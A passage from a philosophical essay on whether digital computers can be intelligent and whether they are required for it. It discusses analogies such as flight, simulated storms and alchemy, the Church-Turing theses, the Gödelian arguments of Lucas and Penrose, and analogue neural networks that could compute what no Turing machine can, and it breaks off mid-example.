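Aeroplanes show that flight is possible in different materials. A bird is made of bone, muscle and feathers, and an airliner is mostly metal and plastic, yet nobody says that the airliner only imitates flying. We judge flight by what a thing does, much as we judge intelligence under the behavioural definition. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry much heavier loads, but a bird can land on a twig, find its own food, heal a wound and produce more birds. An aeroplane is more like Deep Blue than like a general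 intelligence, because it does a few things very well but can't do most of what a bird does.

Aeroplanes also work differently from birds. A bird's flapping wings both hold it up and drive it forward, whereas an aeroplane has fixed wings and a separate propeller or jet. Flight is therefore multiply realizable, but an aeroplane does not reproduce a bird's organisation in a new material. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues that organisation alone is not enough for flight. He calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives any change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Flying fails this test because an aeroplane could keep the same internal pattern while on the ground.

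Birds and aeroplanes both need air, because a wing works by pushing air downwards. Neither could fly on the Moon. Wings can be made of many materials, as long as they are light and strong enough. In *Can Computers Think*, Searle compares a mind with a different chemistry to a diesel engine, which can replace a petrol engine if it delivers enough power. The comparison doesn't show which materials have the powers that a mind needs. Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on a special physical process could compare that process to air and say that every successful design will have to use it.

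An aeroplane is not a simulation, either. A computer can calculate every force on a wing without anything leaving the ground.

### Storms, stomachs and sums

In his best-known analogies, Searle notes that computers can simulate rainstorms and warehouse fires, but nobody expects the simulated rain to get us wet or the simulated fire to burn the house down. He asks why anyone would expect a simulated mind to have real mental processes. A simulation represents a process, while a duplicate has the same effects, and in his view no simulation is by itself a duplicate. He regards mental states as biological phenomena, like digestion and the secretion of bile.

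In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) uses digestion in the same way, since a computational stomach would digest nothing. More helpfully, he compares two artificial hearts. A synthetic heart pumps blood even though it is neither alive nor made of heart muscle, while a computational heart pumps only symbolic blood, however faithfully it models the real organ. The causes and effects in the computer running the model are those of electronic circuits, and people have to interpret its symbols as standing for valves and blood. Harnad compares the model to the equation x² + y² = r², which describes a circle exactly without being round.

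Searle's opponents often reply that simulated arithmetic is real arithmetic. If a program simulates a pocket calculator down to every switch on its chip and you ask it to multiply seven by eight, it gives you 56, and you can use that answer to pay a bill. Arithmetic requires only that the right symbols come out when you put symbols in, and a good simulation meets that requirement.

Music is an intermediate case between arithmetic and storms. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) discusses the SP-1200, an electronic instrument that hip-hop musicians used to make drumbeats. It could not capture the fine timing of a human drummer, so the beats sounded mechanical, but they were still music. The program determines the pattern, and a loudspeaker is needed only to move the air.

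Simon uses the example against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that brains are too complex for anyone to emulate on a computer. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a model can still behave as hurricanes typically do. Simon says a computer model could likewise have human-level intelligence without making every choice that a particular person would make. This answers the worry about accuracy well, but it doesn't answer Searle, because no simulated hurricane gets anyone wet, however accurate it is.

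The calculator example shows that Searle's general rule is too strong, because whether a simulation duplicates something depends on what is being simulated. Chalmers says that a simulation reproduces properties that are organizational invariants and only represents other properties. A hurricane must involve wind, and digestion must break down food, so neither is an invariant. He thinks learning and perception are invariants, because whether something counts as learning depends on the part it plays in the system. Extending this to consciousness requires a separate, more controversial argument, which Harnad rejects.

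### Which of these intelligence resembles

When we judge intelligence by behaviour, it is more like arithmetic than digestion. A machine running a simulated stomach can't digest soup unless someone adds acid and enzymes, which then do all the digesting. But a good enough simulation of a taxi driver, connected to cameras, pedals and a steering wheel, will drive a real passenger to the station. The cameras and motors are not computations, but the simulation chooses the route and decides when to brake, which are the parts of driving that require intelligence. A simulated chess player doesn't need motors, because its moves are real chess moves.

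Harnad accepts much of this. He says that a robot able to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime, would fully explain our ability to behave as we do, whether it worked by secretions or by computations. His main objection is about what thinking feels like. He thinks people confuse simulated thinking with real thinking because only the thinker can observe thinking, whereas anyone can see that simulated planets don't move. But behaviour is as easy to observe as the movement of planets, so we could check whether a machine achieves its goals. *Is machine consciousness impossible?* (2026) gives a more dramatic version of Searle's point, that simulating a nuclear chain reaction causes no blast, but its argument is also about consciousness.

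Harnad also has a doubt that applies to behaviour. The taxi example assumes that engineers can divide a driver into a central computer and the sensors and motors around it. Harnad suspects that this is no more realistic than dividing a heart into a computing core and some pumping attachments, because he thinks the brain is mostly engaged in sensing and moving "through and through". He concedes that only evidence can settle the matter.

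Driving also differs from arithmetic because it depends on speed. A slow calculation can still produce the correct sum, but a driver who brakes too slowly will crash. The arithmetic analogy also depends on someone being able to write the program. It shows that a computer that behaved intelligently would be intelligent, but leaves open whether any computer can behave that way. If the brain relies on an uncomputable process, there may be no suitable program to connect to the taxi.

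### Successes, failures and alchemy

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue by induction from the history of science. They reason that brains produce intelligence, so engineers can probably build something that does too, and they describe this guess as standing on "a mountain of similar-sounding guesses" that turned out to be right. Fire, astronomy, biochemistry and chess-playing all once seemed deeply mysterious, and people now understand them, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a winning streak.

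The streak is less impressive because its cases were drawn only from mysteries that people have solved. The list also mixes understanding a thing with making it. Astronomers explained how planets move without building one, while chemists and chess programmers did build something. The record should also include failures, even though they may be temporary. *Is machine consciousness impossible?* points out that nobody has artificially made even the simplest form of life, so Kelvin's microbe has still not been made. It adds that no artificial agent can reproduce the behaviour of a nematode worm, although researchers finished mapping the worm's 302 neurons in 1986.

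Alchemy is the most famous failure. Renovatio's *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Henry IV of England banned it in 1404, and that his grandson Henry VI issued licences to regulate it in 1440. The alchemists were right that gold can be made, because gold forms in nature. But chemical reactions leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged, so furnaces and acids could not turn lead into gold. Physicists have since used nuclear reactions to make tiny quantities of gold from other elements, at a cost far above its value.

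In the 1960s, Dreyfus compared AI research with alchemy. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to evaluate its AI programme after his brother Stuart, who worked there, put them in touch. Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve specific problems, but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) describes a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Machine translation followed the same pattern. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next decade five government agencies spent about $16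 million on the problem without getting good translations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, said the early workers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

Dreyfus doubted the method, much as a critic of alchemy might have doubted that a furnace could make gold while accepting that gold forms in nature. He thought significant progress on the harder tasks would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

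*AI prediction case study 2* classes his comparison as an outside-view argument, which judges a project by how similar projects have fared. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from a winning streak is also an outside-view argument, but with more encouraging examples. Neither side explains why its examples are the right ones to compare with AI, so neither argument should count for much.

Dreyfus turned out to be right about the delay. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, whereas Newell and Simon had expected chess programs to rely heavily on human-like rules of thumb. Dreyfus himself had reported an early hint of this. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems in logic, while a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without them.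 Machine translation eventually became good through neural networks that learn from huge collections of text, rather than by looking words up in a dictionary. But all these programs ran on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if he thought that chess and translation needed a different kind of machine.

History gives some reason to expect that people will eventually reproduce an ability found in nature, often later than they hoped and by a method they did not foresee. It is much weaker evidence about which materials will work. If Penrose is right, a digital computer is like the alchemist's furnace, and improving it will never be enough. Testing his claim requires evidence about brains and computers, which these analogies don't provide.

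| Analogy | What people reproduced | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea | The same molecule, without a living thing | A product of life need not have a biological origin | The material did not change |
| Aeroplane | Flight, in metal and plastic | Different materials and designs can perform the same function | It still needs air, and does little else that birds do |
| Synthetic heart | Pumping, without heart muscle | An artificial organ can have the same effects as a natural one | It has to move real blood, so a program alone is not enough |
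| Simulated storm or stomach | A description of the process | Some simulations lack the effects that matter | Intelligent behaviour may not need those physical effects |
| Simulated arithmetic | Arithmetic itself | Some simulations are also duplicates | It assumes that a suitable program exists, and speed matters more in driving |
| Drum machine | Music, with cruder timing | A copy need not be exact to be the real thing | It still needs a loudspeaker |
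| Alchemy | No gold by chemical means | A possible goal can be out of reach of a particular method | It does not show that digital computers are the wrong method |

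## Whether a digital computer is enough, and whether it is required

Penrose argues that no digital computer will ever match human intelligence. He is rejecting sufficiency, the claim that a digital computer could be intelligent, given the right program and enough memory and speed. Some early AI researchers believed in necessity, the claim that only a digital computer could be intelligent. Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity, just as a plane can get you to Rome even if a train can too.

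### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975) asserted both claims in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that builds expressions out of symbols and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. The symbols can be any kind of physical pattern. An expression stands for something in the world if the machine can use it to affect that thing or to adjust its own behaviour to it. In a navigation program, for example, marking a bridge as closed changes the route. An expression can also stand for a process that the machine carries out, as a line of a computer program does.

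Their hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be intelligent, and "necessary" to mean that any intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Necessity therefore implies that the human brain is a symbol-manipulating machine at some level of description, not that only electronics can think.

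Newell and Simon accepted that evidence could show the hypothesis is false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which is valuable even though many diseases have other causes. But the comparison does not fit the necessity claim, which a single exception would refute.

Progress in AI is evidence for only one of the two claims, that a digital computer is enough for intelligence. The cognitive science blog iCog argues that if researchers had to make computers work more like brains, with layered networks that learn from examples, then the mind probably doesn't work much like a digital computer. But *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) says that the reasoning abilities of large language models seem to support Newell and Simon's side. Both are partly right. Language models run on digital computers, so their success is evidence that a digital computer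 is enough. However, their abilities come from billions of learned numbers, not from explicit symbols and rules that programmers wrote, so they give little support to Newell and Simon's picture of how an intelligent program would work. Their success also isn't evidence that a digital computer is required, because it doesn't show that other machines must fail.

### From procedures to nature

Another argument for sufficiency doesn't depend on any particular design. It starts from universality, the fact that one Turing machine can simulate any other from a description of it. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, the mathematician Richard Elwes uses this fact to answer people who say that the brain can't be a computer because it isn't built like one. He points out that neural networks and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to their neighbours) aren't built like Turing machines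 either, yet a Turing machine can compute everything they can. A difference in structure is therefore poor evidence of a difference in what a system can compute.

Universality helps only if what the brain does is computable, and the Church–Turing thesis does not establish that. The thesis concerns procedures that a person could follow from exact instructions, and nobody has shown that the brain works by following such a procedure. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments that use the thesis to support a computational theory of the mind and found them unsound. It is easy to make this mistake without noticing. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding it in his own encyclopedia entry on AI.

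Extending the argument from procedures to brains requires a claim about nature. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three such claims. The physical Church–Turing thesis, as defined earlier, corresponds to the one they call "bold".

| Thesis | Claim | What would follow about the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following exact instructions | Nothing, unless the brain follows such instructions |
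| Modest physical | A Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing system computes | A digital computer can compute the same functions, if the brain is a computing system |
| Bold physical | A universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A digital computer can simulate the brain, whether or not the brain computes |
| Super-bold physical | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, such as whether it will ever repeat itself | A digital computer can also settle questions about the brain's unlimited future |

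AI doesn't depend on the super-bold thesis being true. A Turing machine can simulate another Turing machine step by step, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever stop. Similarly, a simulated brain could behave intelligently even if no one could answer every question about its unlimited future.

### The evidence for the physical thesis

Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, gave the best-known argument for the modest thesis in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). Turing had analysed a person who writes one symbol at a time, whereas Gandy considered machines in which many parts change at once. He assumed that parts have a minimum size and that influences between them have a maximum speed, so each part can respond only to a limited neighbourhood in any one step. Gandy made these assumptions precise and proved that a Turing machine can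 compute anything such a machine can. Brains also have many parts that change at once, but the proof covers only discrete, deterministic machines, so it doesn't apply to a brain that depends on continuous voltages or on chance.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a bold version in 1985. His principle, as quoted in *Fundamental Physics and Computation*, requires that a universal machine can "perfectly" simulate every physical system that could be realised by finite means. A Turing machine cannot do this in classical physics, because it works in discrete steps and classical quantities vary continuously. Deutsch argued that quantum theory and a universal quantum computer could satisfy the principle. Copeland and Shagrir avoid the difficulty by requiring only simulation to any specified accuracy.

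The known laws of physics provide more direct support. Copeland and Shagrir report that these laws mostly give rise to functions that a Turing machine can approximate as closely as we like. In a comment on Elwes's post, the mathematical physicist John Baez says he showed this in his undergraduate thesis for the basic equation of quantum mechanics, applied to charged point particles. The result is relevant to brain chemistry because atoms consist of charged particles, but Baez adds that we are nowhere near able to simulate a brain in such detail.

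In a famous exception, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable result. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that their starting state is so complicated that it would hardly arise in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. For these reasons the result is unlikely to be an obstacle to simulating brains, but Pitowsky also concedes that the equation itself does not guarantee computable behaviour.

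Randomness is a greater threat to the bold thesis. The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. According to Copeland and Shagrir, the bold thesis is false if the universe permits both genuine randomness and infinite memory. Elwes thinks the mind is probably computable, but that if it isn't, the most likely reason is that randomness is essential to it.

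Randomness would matter much less to AI than to the thesis. If random events in a taxi driver's brain sometimes make her brake slightly earlier or later, a simulated driver needs variations of about the same size and frequency, but not the same ones in the same order. A computer can generate numbers that look random, and if those aren't good enough, engineers can connect it to a source of physical noise.

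Nobody knows whether the physical theses are true. Piccinini (2011) defends a modest version in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, and Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three are open empirical hypotheses. But a digital computer would be sufficient for AI if it could simulate the brain processes that produce intelligent behaviour. This could be possible even if the bold thesis fails elsewhere, for example because some exotic machine near a black hole could compute what no Turing machine can. Doubts about whether computers can simulate the whole universe are therefore weaker reasons to doubt that they are sufficient for AI, unless someone connects those doubts to the brain, as Penrose tries to do.

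Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some aspect of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have proved AI impossible, but it does not prove that cognition is computable. New physics could still give us good reason to doubt that thinking is computable, even without proving that it isn't.

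### Why universality never gives necessity

If the bold thesis is true, at least of brains, then Chalmers's emulation argument works for digital computers, because one with enough memory and speed could simulate a brain closely enough to behave intelligently. But this would not show that a digital computer is required. Vinyl records play music, even though a digital recording can reproduce any song well enough to satisfy most listeners.

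To show that intelligence requires a digital computer, someone would need a premise about every possible intelligent system, for example that all of them must manipulate discrete symbols. Universality provides no such premise, and if anything it makes the requirement less plausible, because it shows that very different machines can do the same work.

The brain is also a possible counterexample. It is intelligent, so if it isn't a digital computer, intelligence doesn't require one. Anyone who thinks it does has to show that the brain is a digital computer, and Turing thought the nervous system was not a discrete-state machine. Pitowsky was willing to describe the planets as performing computations in their orbits. If every physical process counts as a computation, then every intelligent system is trivially a computer. But so are an analogue circuit and a dish of neurons, so this definition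 gives engineers no reason to prefer a digital machine.

### Simulating a continuous voltage

It can seem doubtful that a digital computer could simulate a brain so closely, because the brain's voltages vary smoothly, whereas the computer works in steps. A simple example shows how much difference this makes. A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, and when a signal briefly raises this voltage, it leaks back towards its resting level. Suppose the voltage starts 10 millivolts (mV) above rest and decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), meaning that at every moment it falls at a rate of one-twentieth of its current value per millisecond. In symbols,

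dV/dt = −V/20, so V(t) = 10e^(−t/20).

After 20 ms the exact value is 10/e, or 3.679 mV.

The simplest simulation treats the rate of decay as constant during each short step. With steps of 1 ms, the program subtracts one-twentieth of the voltage at each step. The voltage falls from 10 mV to 9.5 mV and then to 9.025 mV, and after 20 steps it is 10 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.585 mV. Shorter steps reduce the error.

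| Length of step | Number of steps | Voltage after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 3.585 mV | 0.094 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 3.670 mV | 0.009 mV |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 3.678 mV | 0.001 mV |

Ten times as much computation makes the error about ten times smaller. Neither the program nor a real neuron follows the curve perfectly. In *Subthreshold Voltage Noise of Rat Neocortical Pyramidal Neurones*, Jacobson and colleagues (2005) measured random voltage fluctuations in neurons in slices of rat brain. Their standard deviation was 0.19 mV when the cell was at −75 mV and 0.54 mV at −55 mV, which is nearer the level at which it fires. The simulation's error is about half the smaller figure with steps of 1 ms, and about one-twentieth of it with steps of 0.1 ms. If a brain can think despite its own noise, it is hard to see why a smaller error would stop a simulation from thinking.

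Unlike noise, which pushes the voltage both up and down, this method's errors always make it too low, and a bias shared by billions of simulated neurons could add up. Programmers can avoid this by using shorter steps or a better formula. The example also assumes that we know an equation that a computer can follow, and there would be none for Penrose's process.

### One brain's future and a typical brain

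Small errors can grow. A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, so a difference of a hundredth of a millivolt can occasionally decide whether it fires, and that can affect thousands of other neurons. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

Copeland and Shagrir describe an idealised example, due to Cristopher Moore, in which a particle bounces between mirrors inside a square. Any error in the estimate of its starting position doubles with each round. To predict its position to within half the width of the square after k rounds, one must know where it started to within 2^−(k+1) of the width. Ten rounds require an accuracy of about one part in 2,000. For a hundred rounds in a square one metre wide, one must know the starting position to within about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres, far less than the size of an atomic nucleus.

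The calculation is easy, but the prediction fails because the measurement is not precise enough. The same would be true of a chaotic brain. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* cites modelling work and brain imaging which suggest that the cortex may sometimes be chaotic or weakly chaotic. If so, even an excellent simulation of a particular person would eventually make a choice that the person would not have made.

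But a simulated brain, like the simulated hurricane, can behave like a typical one without matching a particular one exactly. If the noise in her own brain had been slightly different, her brain would also have taken a different course, and she would have been no less intelligent. Jonathan Simon adds that an artificial neural network plainly runs on a computer, yet it is just as hard to predict for anyone who doesn't know its exact settings. Unpredictability is therefore not evidence that a system is uncomputable.

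### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith, the critics whom Jonathan Simon answered with his drum machine, think that mathematics rules out human-level AI altogether. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which in outline is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough to reproduce it.
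3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.

They conclude that human-level AI is impossible. In their sense, a complex system has parts and boundaries that keep changing, draws energy from outside, and behaves in ways that depend on its context and may be chaotic. Averages from its past are also a poor guide to its future. They regard brains and conversations as complex systems of this kind.

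Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects that Landgrebe and Smith, in their second premise, confuse having no known method with there being no possible method. When Turing and others proved that certain functions are uncomputable, they ruled out every program, including those nobody had thought of. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that complex systems would require, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite calls such systems "algorithmic".

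This objection shows only that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved their case, since the required mathematics might still never be developed. Rapaport's better objection is that AI doesn't require a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it either. People vary in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Useful models also leave out detail. A hot-air balloon pilot does better to think about the air's temperature than about each of its atoms.

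The third premise is also doubtful. Engineers built steam engines even though they couldn't predict exactly how the steam would move, and they train neural networks without a theory of what the networks will do. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that we can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

At least one of their claims has held up poorly. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying.

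*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* also examines Landgrebe and Smith's argument that our brains must be doing something other than computing. They reason that we manage well among complex systems, whereas a computer could do so only by modelling those systems accurately, which it can't. Simon replies that we don't manage as well as the argument requires. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People get by with rules of thumb rather than by mastering complex systems, and a computer can use rules of thumb too. This seems right, although it leaves open whether a computer could get by as well as a person in every situation.

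Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right, their argument would not favour a different material. They deny that intelligence is any kind of computation, analogue or digital, and say that we cannot have the models we would need to engineer living things. The lack of such models would count against any machine that engineers had to design from a predictive model, whether they used silicon or neurons.

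### Whether a computer could learn the program

A suitable program might exist but be too hard to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition may be computation, but claim to prove that producing human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for large problems to be solved in practice. For instance, if the time doubled with each added detail of a situation, 300 details would require about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

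Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. She can draw unlimited error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method. Her task is to find a program, below a certain size, that chooses a human-like response somewhat more often than random guessing would. Given a standard assumption in the theory of computation, they prove that no practical method can reliably do this. Real engineers have worse data and less freedom, so they should do no better. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys".

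Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof assumes, without justification, that the example pairs of situations and responses could follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases people care about. Sudoku, for example, is thought to be intractable for grids of unlimited size, but people routinely solve the puzzles printed in newspapers.

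Guerzhoy describes two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the biases of real learning systems, which favour some patterns over others and may happen to suit human behaviour. His reply refutes the claimed proof that machine learning can't succeed, but doesn't show that it will.

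Even if the proof were repaired, it would not be a reason to build the learner from something other than a digital computer. Living neurons or analogue circuits would also have difficulty learning the behaviour from examples, unless they could quickly solve problems that take digital computers impossibly long.

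## What follows if thinking uses uncomputable physics

Penrose's main reason for thinking that the brain uses an uncomputable process comes from mathematics, not neuroscience. He argues that mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could, so something in their brains must go beyond computation. His argument and Lucas's earlier one both start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

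### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some truths about arithmetic, including a coded statement that the system itself is consistent.

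In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson gives the example of a program that lists every proof in the system and stops if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the system is consistent, the program will run forever, but the system can't prove that it will.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the theorem roughly as follows:

1. A machine that follows fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are that system's theorems.
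2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true statement, its "Gödel sentence", that it cannot produce.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

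Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. A machine that adds such sentences automatically has one too. Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because his opponents claim that some single machine can do everything a mind can. This is a fair reply, since one failure per machine would be enough to refute that claim.

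Penrose used a version of the theorem about programs that never stop. Suppose that mathematicians have a reliable method for showing that certain programs run forever, and that this method is itself a program, A. Every program that takes a single number as input is assigned its own number. Given a program's number and an input, A stops only if that program would run forever on that input.

We can now use A to examine each program running on its own number. This task needs only one number as input, so it is also a program on the list, which we can call program k. When program k is given the number k, A is examining its own run. If A stopped, it would have shown that this run never stops, which would be false. A is reliable, so the run must go on forever, and A can never output the result we have just worked out.

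### Whether we can know that we are consistent

Both arguments assume that we know the machine is reliable. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, according to Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. As Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the system can prove that conditional too. To outdo the system, a person would also have to know that it is consistent.

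Recognising that a system is consistent is easy for simple systems, but not in general. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, adds the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers, to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could settle the Riemann hypothesis.

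Penrose was more careful than Lucas. He first concluded only that mathematicians do not use a method they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves nothing false. He then argued that they could hardly be using a method whose soundness they could not know, because they could see that its axioms were true, and a rule that nobody could justify would be "essentially dubious".

Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, replied that a program simulating an ideal mathematician's brain might fill a book the size of the New York telephone directory. We could write it down and still not know whether everything it proved was correct. Chalmers adds that such a program might be a huge neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, rather than anything that looks like a list of axioms and rules. This reply succeeds because we use our brains all the time without being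 able to check how they work.

Penrose had another argument, which Chalmers thought much better. It doesn't require anyone to inspect the program:

1. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. The system made by adding the statement "I am F" to F is also sound, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. But I am now reasoning with exactly that enlarged system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

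This is a contradiction, so I can't know that F captures my reasoning. If the argument worked, scientists could never discover which program a mind runs.

Chalmers traces the contradiction to the second step, where I claim to know that my reasoning is sound. He credits Daryl McCullough with the central idea. Imagine a reasoner who can do arithmetic, notices its own beliefs and is certain that it is consistent. We can use a trick like Gödel's to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the reasoner does not believe G. If the reasoner believed G, it would notice that it did, but it would also infer from G that it did not. Because it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself.

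A mind with uncomputable powers would face the same problem, because the reasoning doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer. The contradiction therefore gives us no reason to think that our minds have such powers. We may well be consistent, but we can't be completely certain of it by our own reasoning. Krajewski (2020) accepts this limit on self-knowledge as a genuine consequence of Gödel's theorems.

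Logicians have since tried to state Penrose's argument exactly, which requires a theory of truth that avoids paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Koellner (2018) shows in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument is invalid in one natural theory. According to *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows the argument to be formalised straightforwardly. But Stern shows in *Proving that the Mind is Not a machine?* that one particular solution to the paradoxes does support an argument that the mind is not a machine. We could not conclude much about brains from this result without an independent reason to prefer that solution.

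### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, now called Gödel's disjunction. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

Here "people" means an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Suppose some machine can prove exactly what people can prove. If people prove only truths, the machine is consistent, so there is a truth that neither the machine nor people can prove. Therefore, either some problems are unsolvable for people, or no machine can prove exactly what they can.

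Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine but did not claim to have proved it. Koellner shows that the disjunction follows from a set of explicit assumptions about proof and truth. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the same assumptions do not rule out the mind being a machine.

| Claim about the idealised mind | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes |
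| The mind can know that some such machine exists | Yes |
| The mind can know of a particular machine that it is the one | No |

You could know that you are a Turing machine without knowing which one, just as you can know that somebody will win a raffle without knowing who.

An AI only has to match real people, who differ from this ideal. Putnam notes that real mathematicians make mistakes and later correct them, so a program that simulated one would have to be able to revise its earlier conclusions, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs of that kind.

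Even if Lucas were right, digital computers could still do a great deal. Lucas thought we could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though not all of it at once. He described the question each machine cannot answer as "niggling, even trivial". A machine that could do everything else a person can would still be extremely intelligent by the behavioural definition.

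### An infinite string in a single number

The failure of these arguments doesn't prove that every physical process is computable. Researchers have described machines that could in theory compute things no Turing machine can, an ability philosophers call hypercomputation.

The best-known example is a neural network. Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of simple units connected in loops. At each step, a unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total, except that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Balcazar (1997) reports that these networks are equivalent to Turing machines if every weight is a fraction. But if a weight can be any real number, its digits can contain an infinite amount of information.

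For example, a list of all computer programs could have a 1 beside each program that eventually stops and a 0 beside each one that runs forever. No Turing machine can produce this infinite string of bits. A network that already had the string stored in one of its weights could look up whether any program stops.

Siegelmann and Sontag stored a more elaborate set of information, with a separate logic circuit design for each input length. They showed that a network of roughly 1,000 units could read the right design from one weight and simulate the circuit. If the time allowed grows exponentially with input length, their networks can correctly apply any yes-or-no rule to strings of 0s and 1s, including uncomputable rules. Costa and Leong (2013) point out that the input, output and control of such networks are all finite. The infinity comes from real-valued weights or probabilities.

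Siegelmann and Sontag used a base-9 code, but base 4 makes the arithmetic simpler. Write each 0 in the string as the digit 1, and each 1 as the digit 3. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is

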